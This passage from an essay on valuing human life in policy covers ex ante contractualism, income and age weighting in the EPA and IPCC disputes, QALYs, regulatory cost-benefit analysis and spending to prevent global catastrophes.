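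Johann Frick defends the ex ante version in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015). In his main example, a virus will kill a million children unless they receive a vaccine, and the government can produce only one kind. A partial vaccine would save every child but leave each with a paralysed leg. A risky vaccine would give each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of perfect health and a 1 in 1,000 chance of death. Frick thinks the government may choose the risky vaccine, as a loving parent would, because it offers every child the better prospect, even though about 1,000 children will die.

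A selective vaccine would fully protect 999,000 children but would certainly fail for 1,000 others, whom doctors can already identify by a genetic trait. Frick thinks the government must now choose the partial vaccine, because each of those 1,000 children can object to certain death, while the others can object only to a limp. The ex post version gives the same verdict on the risky vaccine and the selective one, since 1,000 dead children have the same complaint in both cases. It also seems to rule out ordinary activities such as driving, because somebody will certainly die on the roads next year, and that person's complaint is far stronger than any one traveller's complaint about having to stay at home.

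Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve argue the other side in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!* (2013). They say that if you know you would make the same choice whatever the missing information turned out to be, you should make that choice now. Suppose that a sealed envelope lists the children for whom the risky vaccine will fail. Anyone who agrees with Frick about the selective vaccine would reject the risky one after reading the list, whichever names were on it. By this principle, they should also reject it while the envelope is still sealed. The argument has the same structure as Broome's sealed box example, but doesn't involve money.

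Frick's defenders can answer that a decision has to be justified to people on the evidence available at the time. While the envelope is closed, nobody can identify a child whose prospects are worse under the risky vaccine. This answer seems fair when nobody could have obtained the list, but poor when the government has it but hasn't read it.

Another worry is that the ex ante version might allow a state to choose a few people by lot for lethal medical experiments if the results improved everyone's chances of a long life. Frick replies that we should judge each step when it happens. Once someone has been chosen, the doctors would be killing a person whose objection is no longer discounted by the odds of being picked. The vaccine has no such later step, because nobody needs to do anything more to the children for whom it fails. But this reply wouldn't protect the patients in Broome's first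 case if the government demolished their treatment centre today, because by the time the test results arrived, there would be no further decision for them to object to.

The ex ante version also gives an awkward answer to Broome's choice between one known victim and a thousand unknown ones. In a country of 50 million, each person's risk of being among the thousand is only 1 in 50,000, so the known victim has by far the strongest complaint, and the theory implies choosing the thousand deaths. Frick can avoid this conclusion because he doesn't think contractualism is the whole of morality. For him, the number of deaths also counts, and may decide the matter when the difference is large enough. The theory seems to need some such addition, since it would otherwise share the fault Broome found in Mishan's method.

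Even with that addition, the ex ante version can give officials a reason to avoid finding out who is at risk. Suppose the risky vaccine fails in children with an unknown genetic trait, and a laboratory could discover which children have it. The test would turn the risky vaccine into the selective one, so a minister who wanted to use the vaccine would have a reason not to order the test. Hammitt and Treich make a similar point about cost-benefit analysis, where supporters and opponents of a project may have strategic reasons to produce or withhold information about who is at risk.

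## Whether a finite figure treats people as equals

Officials usually know roughly how rich and how old the people at risk are, even when they don't know their names. If a government values safety by what people would pay for it, wealth and age can both change the figure.

Suppose smoke from a new factory would give each of the 100,000 people in a nearby town a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, which amounts to one expected death. The table shows what people would pay to avoid this risk in a rich town, in a poor town and on average across the country. The values per life come from *Valuing Excess Deaths Caused by Climate Change* (Bressler and Heal, 2022).

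| | Payment per person | Value of one expected death |
|---|---|---|
| Rich town | $300 | $30 million |
| Poor town | $50 | $5 million |
| National average | $110 | $11 million |

The factory is worth $8 million to its owners and customers, who all live elsewhere. If analysts use each town's own value, the factory fails a cost-benefit test beside the rich town and passes beside the poor one, although it would kill the same number of people in either place. If they use the national average, it fails in both places.

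American and British agencies use one average value for everybody. Bressler and Heal quote the EPA's science advisers, who said in 2000 that values that varied with income would raise "difficult moral, ethical, and political issues". The British Treasury gives equity as its reason for using a single average.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that using a single average value of life for everyone can harm the poor. If a safety rule makes car buyers pay $70 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, anyone who would pay only $50 is worse off, and the government has overruled their judgement about how to spend their own money. Sunstein accepts that the objection is much weaker when other people pay. If the factory stays away, the poor town gets cleaner air without paying for it, so a higher value for its residents' lives does them no harm.

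Even when protection is free to the people who receive it, the government can set the wrong priorities if it equalises the value of life and nothing else. Suppose the state will spend the same sum in each town on either removing a 1 in 100,000 risk or improving transport. People in the poor town would pay $50 for the safety and $60 for better buses, but an analyst who uses the national average values the safety at $110 and chooses it. People in the rich town would pay $300 for the safety and $200 for a faster road, but the analyst uses the same $110 figure and builds the road. Both towns get the option they like less. Broome calls this kind of result inefficient, because the state could make people better off at no extra cost.

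### Lives in rich and poor countries

A national average also covers only one country, so the value of a life can still differ between countries. In 1995 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research for governments, was preparing its second major report. The journalist Fred Pearce reported in *Global row over value of human life* (1995) that one chapter valued lives at from $1.5 million in the richest countries down to $100,000 in poorer ones. India's environment minister, Kamal Nath, called the calculations "absurd and discriminatory". At a meeting in Geneva that July, delegates from India, China, Brazil, Cuba and other countries vetoed a summary of the chapter. They wanted one value for every life, preferably the higher one.

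The economist David Pearce, one of the chapter's authors, refused to revise it and described the dispute as "scientific correctness versus political correctness". He said that the IPCC hadn't asked for a common value, and that using an average wouldn't change the conclusions much. But Times Higher Education reported that, according to the amended summary, valuing every life equally would have reversed the chapter's conclusion. The campaigner Aubrey Meyer pointed out that the comparison was close. The chapter put the damage from a doubling of carbon dioxide at 1.5% to 2% of world output, and the cost of preventing it at more than 2%.

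Broome thinks the delegates misunderstood the authors, who were reporting what people in different countries would pay and had said that later weighting could make the values equal. But the authors didn't insist on the weighting, and the delegates were right to object, because without it the sums would have given poor people's deaths very little influence on climate policy.

In 2001 the IPCC discussed using one average value of a life for all countries. The IPCC's *The Use of Average Damages* cites an estimate of about $1 million. Compared with the 1995 figures, this estimate would have raised the value tenfold in the poorer countries and lowered it by a third in the richest.

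### The EPA's social cost of carbon

The dispute returned in 2023, when the EPA revised its social cost of carbon, an estimate in dollars of the harm from each extra tonne of carbon dioxide. Deaths account for more than half of that cost. The EPA gives every American life the same value, but it scales the value of other lives to their country's average income, so one Swiss life counts about as much as 20 Bangladeshi lives. The EPA says these figures measure what people are willing to pay, not how much the EPA values the risks they face. Broome replies that the EPA adds the figures up to guide policy, and so treats saving one Swiss person as equal in value to saving 20 Bangladeshis.

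Whether the value of a life varies with income makes a large difference to estimates of climate harm. Tamma Carleton and colleagues estimated the harm from climate deaths at $15 to $65 per tonne of carbon dioxide with values based on income, and at $46 to $144 with one average value for the whole world.

The EPA defends its method with the test of whether the winners could compensate the losers, known as the Kaldor–Hicks criterion after the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks. It appealed to economists in 1939 because they could apply it without comparing one person's wellbeing with another's. Broome says that economists discredited it 70 years ago, when Scitovsky and Gorman found the contradictions described earlier, and that Kaldor and Hicks never argued for it.

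Broome also gives a counterexample. Dives lives in a castle, and the hovel of a poor man, Lazarus, slightly spoils the view. Dives would be willing to pay Lazarus enough to make him content to move to a worse neighbourhood. Suppose somebody moves Lazarus there but Dives pays him nothing. The Kaldor–Hicks criterion counts this as an improvement, although Dives gains a little and Lazarus loses a lot.

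Defenders of the criterion usually reply that taxes can make up for such losses, or that people who lose from one policy will gain from another. Economists disagree about whether this is true within a country. Bressler and Heal argue that it clearly isn't true of climate change, because no world government can tax the winners and nobody will compensate people in Niger for deaths that American emissions cause decades later. The EPA doesn't follow the criterion consistently, since it ignores differences in income when it values American lives.

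Broome would weight each person's dollars so that a year of healthy life has the same value for everyone. He would apply these distributional weights to everything a person pays for, not only to safety. In the two-town example, if the residents are alike in age and health, the weight is 2.2 in the poor town and about 0.37 in the rich one. The safety measure is then worth $110 per person in both towns. The buses are worth $132 and the road about $73, so each town gets what it prefers.

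The weights would differ greatly between countries. Broome suggests that when income rises by 1%, the amount people will pay for a healthy year rises by about 1.4%. Swiss incomes are about 20 times Bangladeshi ones, so a dollar would count about 66 times as much in Bangladesh as in Switzerland. This would apply to crops and houses as well as lives, and a rich country that used the weights for its whole budget would have to spend much more of it abroad. Few governments would welcome that, though Broome probably would, since he thinks fairness requires redistribution to poorer countries anyway.

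### The senior discount

Americans had a similar argument about age in 2003. The Bush administration had proposed a law, Clear Skies, to cut pollution from power stations. One EPA analysis valued the death of a person over 70 at $2.3 million and the death of anyone younger at $3.7 million. The Center for Effective Government's *Graham Advises Agencies on Valuing Lives of Seniors* traces the difference to a British survey from 1982. Opponents called it the "senior death discount". Some protesters at a public meeting in Los Angeles wore stickers reading "Senior Discount, 37% Off", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Placing Lower Value on Senior Lives Stirs Anger*.

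The EPA's main analysis put the benefits of Clear Skies at $93 billion, while the alternative analysis, which applied the discount, put them at $11 billion. The discount explains less than half of the gap, because even taking 37% off every benefit would have left about $59 billion. The alternative analysis also used a lower value for younger people than the main analysis did.

In May the head of the EPA, Christine Todd Whitman, promised to stop using the discount. John Graham, the White House official who reviewed regulations and had championed the approach, then told all agencies to drop it. EPA's *Public Listening Sessions* quotes the official reason, that the evidence on age and the VSL was "mixed". Graham had described some of this evidence in a speech that February, *Valuing Health* (2003). Some studies found that 40-year-olds and 60-year-olds put about the same value on a small reduction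 in risk, although the younger group stood to lose twice as many years. He suggested that the older group might have more money or value their remaining years more highly.

Graham still wanted agencies to count years of life as well as lives. He told the Los Angeles Times that recent rules had valued a year at $172,000 for people under 65 and $273,000 for older people. Although the yearly figure was higher for older people, an older person with 10 years left would count for $2.7 million, about 60% less than the $6.9 million for a younger person with 40 years left. That discount is much larger than the one that caused the protests.

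### Lives, years or healthy years

The choice of unit matters even when nobody mentions money. Suppose a health department can afford only one of two programmes. A vaccine would save 100 people in their seventies, who would each live another 10 years. A breathing aid would save 50 disabled young adults, who would each live another 24 years. To calculate quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), the department counts each year as 0.9 for the older group and 0.6 for the disabled group.

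| | Vaccine | Breathing aid |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 100 | 50 |
| Life-years gained | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| QALYs gained | 900 | 720 |

The vaccine wins on lives and on QALYs, but the breathing aid wins on life-years.

Counting lives is simple, and it satisfies the people who protested against the senior discount. However, it counts a treatment that postpones death by a month the same as one that postpones it by 50 years. Supporters of life-years object that saving a life always means extending it, so a longer extension is a bigger benefit. Graham, drawing on the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", adds that people who didn't know their own age, health or wealth might rationally choose the policy that produced the most healthy years, since they could turn out to be anyone.

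Disability advocates object to the last row of the table. If the young adults weren't disabled, the department would count each of their years at close to 1 and the breathing aid would rank first, so they lose out only because of their disability. Ari Ne'eman made a similar complaint about ventilators.

Broome replies, as he does about other scarce treatments, that fairness may count against choosing the healthier patients, and in this case he thinks it may call for a lottery. But he doesn't think this shows that a year in poor health is as good as a year in good health. Suppose two equally expensive treatments would save the life of the only patient, one leaving her healthy and the other leaving her ill. Nobody would toss a coin between them, so good health must have some value.

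In *Respecting equality in economic option appraisal*, Franklin (2022) argues that this doesn't go far enough, and that a year of anyone's future life should count the same, however rich or healthy they are. He can still accept Broome's verdict about the single patient, because he lets people decide how much their own health matters to them and objects only to treating one person's year as worth more than another's.

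In Franklin's main example, Richard, who is rich and busy, and Polly, who is relatively poor, each pay £30 for a weekly medical check-up. The government proposes to make the check-ups free, but patients would have to queue for two hours. Richard values two hours at £305 and Polly values them at £15, so in money he would lose £275 and she would gain £15. Adjusting for how much more a pound matters to Polly narrows the gap, but on Franklin's assumptions Richard's loss is still nearly twice her gain. Both would save the same money and lose the same time, so the result depends on treating Richard's time as more valuable because he is rich enough to enjoy it more.

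Franklin would count the two hours equally and measure everything else in time. At the rate each of them trades money for time, £30 is worth four hours to Polly and about 12 minutes to Richard. Polly gains two hours overall and Richard loses an hour and 48 minutes, so the free service comes out ahead by about 12 minutes.

Franklin's measure protects poor and disabled people much better than the usual method, but it has an odd result for people whose lives are barely worth living. Such a person might give up several years of life for a small comfort, and the measure would then count that comfort as heavily as several years of anyone else's life.

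### Whether unequal figures deny equal worth

Franklin, the delegates in Geneva and the protesters in Los Angeles all rely on versions of the same argument. If people have equal worth, their deaths should count equally, so setting a lower value on the lives of people who are poorer or have fewer years left treats them as worth less.

This is less convincing about years than about wealth. Most people would rather live another 40 years than another 10, but they don't think they would be worth less as a person if they had only 10 left. A government can apply the same judgement to different people while giving equal weight to each person's interests. It might still decide that favouring the young is unfair, but it would need a further argument.

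Wealth is different, because an income-based figure largely measures how much money people can spare. Broome concedes that a year of life may typically go better for a rich person. But in surveys, happiness rises far less than in proportion to a country's income, so that difference can't justify counting one Swiss life as 20 Bangladeshi ones. Life expectancy in Switzerland is about 15% higher than in Bangladesh, so counting years of life from birth would reduce the ratio from 20 to about 1.15.

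Unequal payments can be fair when they compensate for lost income. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the American compensation fund paid $250,000 for every victim and $100,000 for each spouse and dependant, plus an amount based on the victim's expected earnings. The health economist Howard Steven Friedman argues that every claimant should have received the same amount. Sunstein, reviewing Friedman's book in The New York Review of Books, defends income-based awards in wrongful death cases because they replace money the family has lost. A safety regulator isn't replacing anyone's income, so Sunstein's defence doesn't justify giving high earners more protection.

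Most of these complaints could be met with a better finite value. The delegates would have accepted $1.5 million for everyone, and the older Americans wanted the same figure as their neighbours. An infinite value would make everybody equal, and on Jakobovits's view it would protect people with only an hour to live. But the health department would then have no reason to prefer either programme, since both would save something infinitely valuable. Every tonne of carbon dioxide that added to the risk of death would have an infinite cost, including the tonnes emitted by ambulances and hospitals. Some critics in 1995 rejected any price on life. They could compare the vaccine and the breathing aid without using dollars, but they would still have to choose whether to count lives, years of life or healthy years.

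## What happens to safety decisions with and without a figure

In the United States, each agency that values lives in dollars chooses its own figure. White House guidance from 2003 noted that academic estimates ran from $1 million to $10 million but didn't recommend a value, according to the Congressional Research Service's *How Agencies Monetize “Statistical Lives” Expected to Be Saved By Regulations*.

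The US Department of Transportation now values a statistical life at $14.2 million, according to its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), whose values were updated in March 2026. *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026) gives a central value of $14.1 million for health. The EPA's central figure is $7.4 million in 2006 prices, which The Daily Beast puts at roughly $11.7 million today.

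Britain's Department for Transport values a prevented road death at more than £2 million. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which decides what treatments the National Health Service (NHS) in England should fund, instead uses a threshold for the cost of each QALY gained. For about two decades this threshold was £20,000 to £30,000. The British government agreed to raise it in December 2025 as part of a drug-pricing deal with the United States.

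| Body | What it values | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| US Department of Transportation | One statistical life | $14.2 million |
| US health department | One statistical life | $14.1 million (range $6.6 million to $21.5 million) |
| US health department | One QALY | $726,000 |
| EPA | One statistical life | About $11.7 million |
| UK Department for Transport | One prevented death | More than £2 million |
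| NICE | One QALY | £25,000 to £35,000 |

The American figures are less current than they look, because both departments start from values they adopted more than ten years ago and adjust them each year for prices and incomes. These adjustments have raised the figures by more than half, and they are now nearly twice the OECD's recent average for the United States.

The health department also derives a value for a year of life. A 40-year-old American can expect to live 40.7 more years. If each year counts 3% less than the one before, they are equivalent to 23.1 years today, and dividing the $14.1 million for a whole life by 23.1 gives $611,000 a year. A discount rate of 7%, which gives future years less weight, raises the figure to $1.03 million because the same total is divided by a smaller number of years.

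### From 4,500 deaths to a verdict

In 2024 the EPA tightened its limit on PM2.5, fine particles less than 2.5 micrometres across, from 12 micrograms per cubic metre of air to 9. Breathing these particles raises the risk of early death. To value a rule like this, analysts estimate how much pollution it will remove and use health studies to estimate how many deaths that will prevent. They then multiply that number by the value of a statistical life and add smaller sums for illnesses prevented.

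Hubbell and Krupnick (2026), in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, quote the agency's results for 2032. The new limit would prevent up to 4,500 early deaths and bring up to $46 billion in net benefits, or as much as $77 in health benefits for each dollar spent. If the cost is C, then 77C − C = $46 billion, so C is about $605 million and the benefits are about $46.6 billion. The cost is roughly $134,000 for each death prevented.

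A second rule from 2024, which tightened limits on mercury and other toxic metals from coal-fired power stations, did much worse. Inside Climate News' *Without Weighing Costs to Public Health, EPA Rolls Back Air Pollution Standards* reports that the EPA expected it to produce $300 million in health benefits and $130 million in climate benefits between 2028 and 2037, at a cost of $860 million. The table shows the results for both rules if the value of a life changes and all health benefits change in proportion.

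| Value of a life | Fine particles: benefits (cost $0.6 billion) | Toxic metals: benefits (cost $860 million) |
|---|---|---|
| Halved | $23 billion | $280 million |
| As used in 2024 | $47 billion | $430 million |
| Doubled | $93 billion | $730 million |

The first rule passes in every row, and the second, on toxic metals, fails in all of them. The toxic metals rule would break even only if the value of a life were about 2.4 times as high, but the estimate of its benefits left out much of the harm from the metals themselves because the agency couldn't put a monetary value on it.

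The exact figure matters only when the cost per death prevented is close to it, as with the filters in the earlier dust example. The benefits of the fine-particle limit would exceed its costs even at $0.7 million per death prevented, the lowest American value after correcting for missing studies. At $11.7 million, the limit would need to prevent only about 52 deaths a year to justify its cost, so the estimate of 4,500 could be more than 80 times too high without changing the result.

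This calculation didn't set the limit, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that the EPA may not consider costs when it sets national air quality standards. Hubbell and Krupnick point out that such analyses are still an important part of how the agency justifies its rules to the public. The agency's press release for the new limit opened with these numbers.

### The EPA stops pricing cleaner air

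In January 2026 the EPA announced that it would stop putting a money value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone. Figures from the Cato Institute imply that the EPA's air quality rules had supplied about two-thirds of the monetised benefits of all major federal regulations between 2006 and 2016.

The change came with a rule on pollution from new gas turbines, most of which generate electricity. When the agency proposed the rule in 2024, it estimated long-term health benefits of up to $670 million, according to E&E News' *EPA drops consideration of life-saving impacts from air pollution rule*. In its analysis of the weaker final version, the EPA (2026) gave no dollar value for health benefits. It did estimate that stricter limits on some turbines would cost $19.4 million by 2032 and that looser limits on others would save between $53 million and $106 million through lower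 fuel bills.

The agency's main reason was that its past estimates had given people "a false sense of precision". It had often published single figures, although the number of deaths, the value of a death and the discount rate were all uncertain. Hubbell and Krupnick reply that the EPA has published ranges and tested its assumptions for decades, with the approval of several scientific review panels. Hubbell has a stake in this, having led the EPA team that developed the software for these estimates, but the reply is convincing. If a single figure is too precise, the agency can publish a range instead. The agency also gave the cost of the turbine rule to three significant figures while admitting that it didn't know how many turbines companies would build.

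The agency had a better argument against one of its shortcuts, which was to multiply the tons of pollution removed by a national average benefit per ton when it couldn't model a rule in full. A ton released upwind of a city harms far more people than a ton released in a desert. This is a good reason to distrust the shortcut for a small rule about a few turbines, but not a reason for the agency to stop pricing benefits when it can model a rule in full.

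The EPA also questioned whether cleaning air that already meets the national standard does much good. Hubbell and Krupnick answer that air that meets the standard can still be harmful. Most of the experts the EPA has consulted think that the risk of death keeps falling in proportion as the air gets cleaner. Hubbell and Krupnick accept that the evidence is weaker below about 8 micrograms, but this justifies giving a wider range of estimates rather than no estimate at all.

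### Whether an unpriced death counts as zero

The most common criticism is that leaving a benefit unpriced amounts to valuing it at zero. The Environmental Defense Fund's *Trump EPA Rule Places No Value on Americans’ Health and Well-Being* makes this charge, and The Regulatory Review's *Valuing and Devaluing Regulatory Benefits* (2026) describes the effect in similar terms. An EPA spokesperson told Gizmodo that the agency still considers the effects on health but is not monetising them for now.

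The agency is right that people can consider something without pricing it, as the cotton dust limits showed. But the cotton dust law specified how far the regulator had to reduce the danger. In the turbine analysis, the EPA removed the price from one side of the calculation and left the other in dollars, without saying how to weigh the two. RAND's bombing study had the same flaw.

The agency not only refused to put a price on life but also left the number of deaths from emissions out of its turbine analysis, though it promised to keep estimating the emissions themselves. People who think it wrong to price life, or who think each life is infinitely valuable, might still want to know that number. The EPA's yearly estimates for nitrogen oxides, which help form fine particles and ozone, add up to anything from a fall of 765 tons by 2032 to a rise of 220 tons. So readers learn that the rule will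 save money, but not whether it will reduce deaths or increase them. The analysis also counts fuel savings over each turbine's 30-year life, but emissions only until 2032.

The agency used the same approach for much larger decisions during 2026. Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington, found that later rules repeated the January wording and ruled out money values for health even as background information. In February the EPA repealed the 2024 limits on toxic metals and claimed savings of $670 million. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program (2026) notes that the agency again chose not to put a money value on the harm to public health. On the 2024 estimates, though, the repeal would have passed a cost-benefit test even with that harm included.

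It probably did make a difference for power stations. That February the EPA had also withdrawn its finding that greenhouse gases endanger health, along with its greenhouse gas limits for vehicles. On 14 September it signed a partial repeal of the limits for power stations, according to the EPA's *Greenhouse Gas Standards and Guidelines for Fossil Fuel-Fired Power Plants*. Burning less fuel also reduces fine particles and ozone, so these repeals affect health directly as well as through the climate.

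Neal Fann, Daniel Mork and Bryan Hubbell supplied the missing estimates in November, in Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding*. They predicted that the power station and vehicle repeals, together with a planned weakening of other vehicle standards, would cause 95,000 early deaths between 2032 and 2050. They valued the health benefits lost by repealing the greenhouse gas standards at about $780 billion. For power stations alone, the lost health benefits are more than double the savings estimated by the EPA, so the power station repeal would still narrowly fail a cost-benefit test if the value of a life were halved. With climate damage included, the total losses from the two greenhouse gas repeals are more than five times the savings.

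These forecasts cover more than twenty years and depend on Americans' future electricity use and on the health studies that the EPA now questions. But the public still learns more from a doubtful estimate of 95,000 deaths than from no estimate. It is harder to show that the missing figures caused the repeals, because the officials who stopped pricing the benefits of strict rules also wanted looser ones, and might have loosened the rules whatever the analysis showed.

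### Spending per life saved

American programmes have spent very different amounts to save a life. *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Cost-Effectiveness* (1995), by Tammy Tengs and colleagues, collected published estimates for 587 measures. Some saved more money than they cost, while others cost more than $10 billion for each year of life saved. The median cost per life-year was $19,000 for medical measures, $48,000 for preventing injuries and $2.8 million for controlling toxic substances.

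In *The Opportunity Costs of Haphazard Social Investments in Life-Saving* (1996), Tengs and John Graham estimated how many lives were lost to this unevenness. They looked at 185 measures that together cost about $21.4 billion a year and prevented about 56,700 deaths. Spending the same money on the most cost-effective measures could have prevented about 60,000 more.

Politicians and commentators often cited this result as proof that environmental rules were killing 60,000 Americans a year. Lisa Heinzerling, who co-wrote *Priceless*, showed in 2002 that it was no such proof, because the government had never adopted most of the environmental measures on the list. Many of the avoidable deaths came from failing to fund cheap medical and safety programmes. The estimates also ignored benefits such as preventing non-fatal illness, and they discounted cancers that would appear decades later, which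 made controls on toxic substances look worse.

Even so, the unevenness is hard to defend entirely. Some of it may be deliberate, since people can reasonably want more protection from a factory's chemicals than from risks they choose themselves. But that hardly explains a difference of more than a hundredfold between the medians, which nobody had decided on. A government can also find many of its mistakes without putting a value on life. If one programme spends $19,000 to save a year of life and another spends $2.8 million, moving money from the second to the first saves more years of life, whatever a life is worth. As with the highway department's barriers, the government would still have to decide the size of the total budget.

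Britain has a similar gap, although its agencies use official figures. Broome notes that the railways and the health service spend very different sums to save a life. In the mid-1990s the government decided not to equip the whole rail network with automatic train protection, which stops trains that pass red signals. The system would have cost more than £10 million for each death prevented. After collisions at Southall in 1997 and Ladbroke Grove in 1999 killed 38 people, the railways fitted a simpler system across the network.

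The health service will pay much less to save a life. The American health department calculates that a 40-year-old has 19.5 QALYs left, after discounting at 3%. At NICE's threshold, saving that person's life is worth about £490,000 to £680,000, perhaps a quarter of what the transport department would pay to prevent their death on the road.

The transport value is meant to measure what people would pay for safety, while a health threshold should reflect what else the NHS could do with the money, so a gap between them isn't necessarily a mistake. However, if people value their lives as highly as the transport figure implies, the country could do more good by spending less on expensive railway safety and more on health care. The gap is easier to explain politically, because a train crash kills many people at once and leads to a public inquiry, while a patient who dies because the NHS didn't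 fund a drug rarely appears in the news.

### When costs cost lives

Spending too much on safety might kill people. Richer people tend to live longer because they can afford better food, housing and medical care, so a rule that makes people poorer may shorten some lives. In 1990 Ralph Keeney estimated that every $7.25 million in costs could lead to one death.

The White House applied this idea in 1992. OSHA, the workplace safety agency, wanted to limit exposure to chemicals in construction, shipping and farming, and expected its rule to cost $163 million a year and save between 8 and 13 lives. James MacRae, an official who reviewed regulations, divided the cost by $7.5 million and suggested that the rule might cause about 22 deaths, more than it would prevent.

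The argument appeals to people who refuse to weigh lives against money, because it compares lives with lives. But the estimates behind it are weak. Poverty can make people ill, but illness also makes people poor, and education may improve both health and income. The effect also depends on who pays. A cost that falls on wealthy shareholders probably shortens few lives, while one that raises heating bills may shorten many more. In the short run, falling incomes don't seem to raise the death rate. The economist Christopher Ruhm found in 2000 that American death rates usually fell when unemployment rose, partly because fewer people died on the roads.

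In 1999 Randall Lutter, John Morrall and Kip Viscusi estimated more carefully that costs cause one death for every $15 million, or about $30 million at today's prices. That is more than twice the American VSL. A rule that passes an ordinary cost-benefit test because of the deaths it prevents will therefore nearly always prevent more deaths than its costs cause, so counting the deaths from costs adds little to the usual test. On this estimate, the 2024 fine-particle limit might cause about 20 deaths a year while preventing up to 4,500. An agency that doesn't estimate the deaths a rule prevents can't make this comparison.

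The argument is much stronger where a budget is fixed. If the NHS buys an expensive drug, it has less money for other patients. Karl Claxton and colleagues estimated in 2015 that the NHS produced one more QALY for each extra £13,000 or so it spent. On that estimate, a new drug that costs £35,000 per QALY takes away nearly three years of healthy life from other patients for each year it provides. Nobody can identify those patients, while the people who need the drug can campaign for it. The exact ratio is uncertain because Claxton's estimate relies on comparing local spending and death rates.

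### Taboo trade-offs

Experiments by the psychologist Philip Tetlock suggest one reason why officials avoid talking about figures for the value of a life, even if those figures can help governments save more lives. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), Tetlock and colleagues asked people to judge a hospital administrator. In one version of the story, he could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy or use the money for the hospital's other needs. In another, he had to choose which of two dying boys would receive the only available liver.

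Tetlock calls the choice between Johnny and the money a taboo trade-off, because it sets a sacred value against money, and the choice between the boys a tragic one, because both sides are sacred. People thought better of Robert if he took a long time to choose between the boys. But they thought worse of him if he took a long time to choose between Johnny and the money, even if he saved Johnny in the end.

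Companies face the same reaction in court. In an experiment that Viscusi published in 2000, people eligible for jury service were harsher on a carmaker if it had compared the cost of a safer design with the value of the lives at stake. They also tended to award higher damages when the company had used a higher value of life, so a company that took safety more seriously could end up paying more. This supports Calabresi's point that the law punishes such calculations.

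These were reactions to short stories about imaginary people, and they don't show that people are wrong to be offended. Someone who quickly puts a price on a child may be a worse administrator in other ways. But the reactions give officials a reason to keep quiet about their trade-offs or describe them differently. Robert could have said that $1 million would pay for nurses who would save several other children, which turns a taboo choice into a tragic one. That claim may well be true in a hospital with a fixed budget. But a minister who rejects a safety rule to keep petrol cheap can't honestly describe the choice as one between lives. The minister has to tell people how many deaths the government will accept for cheaper petrol or leave the number out.

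## What finite values imply for spending against catastrophes

A minister who keeps petrol cheap can use past accidents to estimate how many deaths will result. Governments have no such record for human extinction, but they still have to decide how much to spend on preventing it. People who disagree about the value of life will choose very different amounts, even if they count only people who are already alive.

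Suppose a programme would lower the chance of human extinction this year by one in a million. Each of the 340 million people in the United States would face one micromort less risk, so the programme would save 340 expected American lives. At $10 million per life, that is worth $3.4 billion, or $10 a person.

If every life is infinitely valuable, the government has no reason to prefer the programme to a lifeguard who rescues a single swimmer.

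A government that compares deaths first and costs second would spend its money wherever it reduces expected deaths most. At the higher estimate for Missouri's cable barriers, $200,000 per death prevented, $3.4 billion would prevent 17,000 deaths. The government would fund the barriers first as long as enough suitable roads remained. Someone who gives lives a finite value would choose the same order, because they would also start with the cheapest way to prevent a death, but they would stop sooner. With a VSL of $10 million, a government turns down anything that costs more than $10 million per expected death prevented. On the lexical view, it keeps buying safety until no further spending would prevent a death, however little that leaves for schools and pensions.

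People who reject putting a price on life would ask how much danger each person faces. On Keating's approach, a one-in-a-million risk may be too small to count as significant, but a 1% chance of dying in a catastrophe plainly would. Something like the feasible standard would then require the government to reduce that risk as far as the economy could bear, even if the cost per life saved far exceeded $10 million.

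### The ordinary cost-benefit case

Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that the United States should spend far more on preventing catastrophes, even if future generations don't matter. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people.

Their estimate of the danger comes from the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the chance of an existential catastrophe (one that destroys humanity's long-term potential) in the next 100 years at 10% from AI and 3% from engineered pandemics. He put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war in the same period at 5%. Together these give about a 17% chance of a global catastrophe in a century, or 1.85% in a decade if the risk is constant. Since at least five people in nine would die in such a catastrophe, an average American has about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years,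 roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

Shulman and Thornley propose a package of measures including prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, monitoring of waste water for new pathogens, stronger arms control and research on AI safety. They estimate that it would cost about $320 billion over a decade, and budget $400 billion. The table shows their most cautious calculation beside the one they think more reasonable.

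| | Cautious | More reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the chance of catastrophe over the decade | 0.1 percentage points | 0.5 percentage points |
| Value of a statistical life | $7 million | $11.8 million |
| Yearly discount rate | 7% | 3% |
| Expected American lives saved | 181,500 | about 917,000 |
| Value today | $646 billion | $8.05 trillion |
| Benefit per dollar spent | $1.60 | over $20 |

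Both columns assume that the government pays everything at the start and gets all the benefit at the end. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive. Their share of the benefit in the cautious column is $517 billion, which still exceeds the cost.

The argument's weak point is its claim that the package would lower the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a huge number of worlds that fit our evidence, and suggest that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. They call this a low bar, and it may be, but they offer no measurement to support the claim. If the package lowered the risk by only 0.01 points, it would be worth about $160 billion even with the higher VSL and the lower discount rate, and it would fail the cost-benefit test.

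The value of a life matters less. With a VSL of $0.7 million, the lowest American figure after correcting for missing studies, a fall of 0.5 points would still be worth about $480 billion at a 3% discount rate. According to The Regulatory Review's *COVID-19 and Uncertainties in the Value Per Statistical Life*, uncertainty about how many deaths a pandemic measure prevents may likewise matter more than uncertainty about the VSL.

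Ord's estimates matter too, although Shulman and Thornley say they needn't be accurate. Lowering a 1.85% risk by 0.1 percentage points means removing about a twentieth of it, which seems achievable for $400 billion. If the true risk is ten times smaller, the package would have to remove more than half of it to achieve the same reduction.

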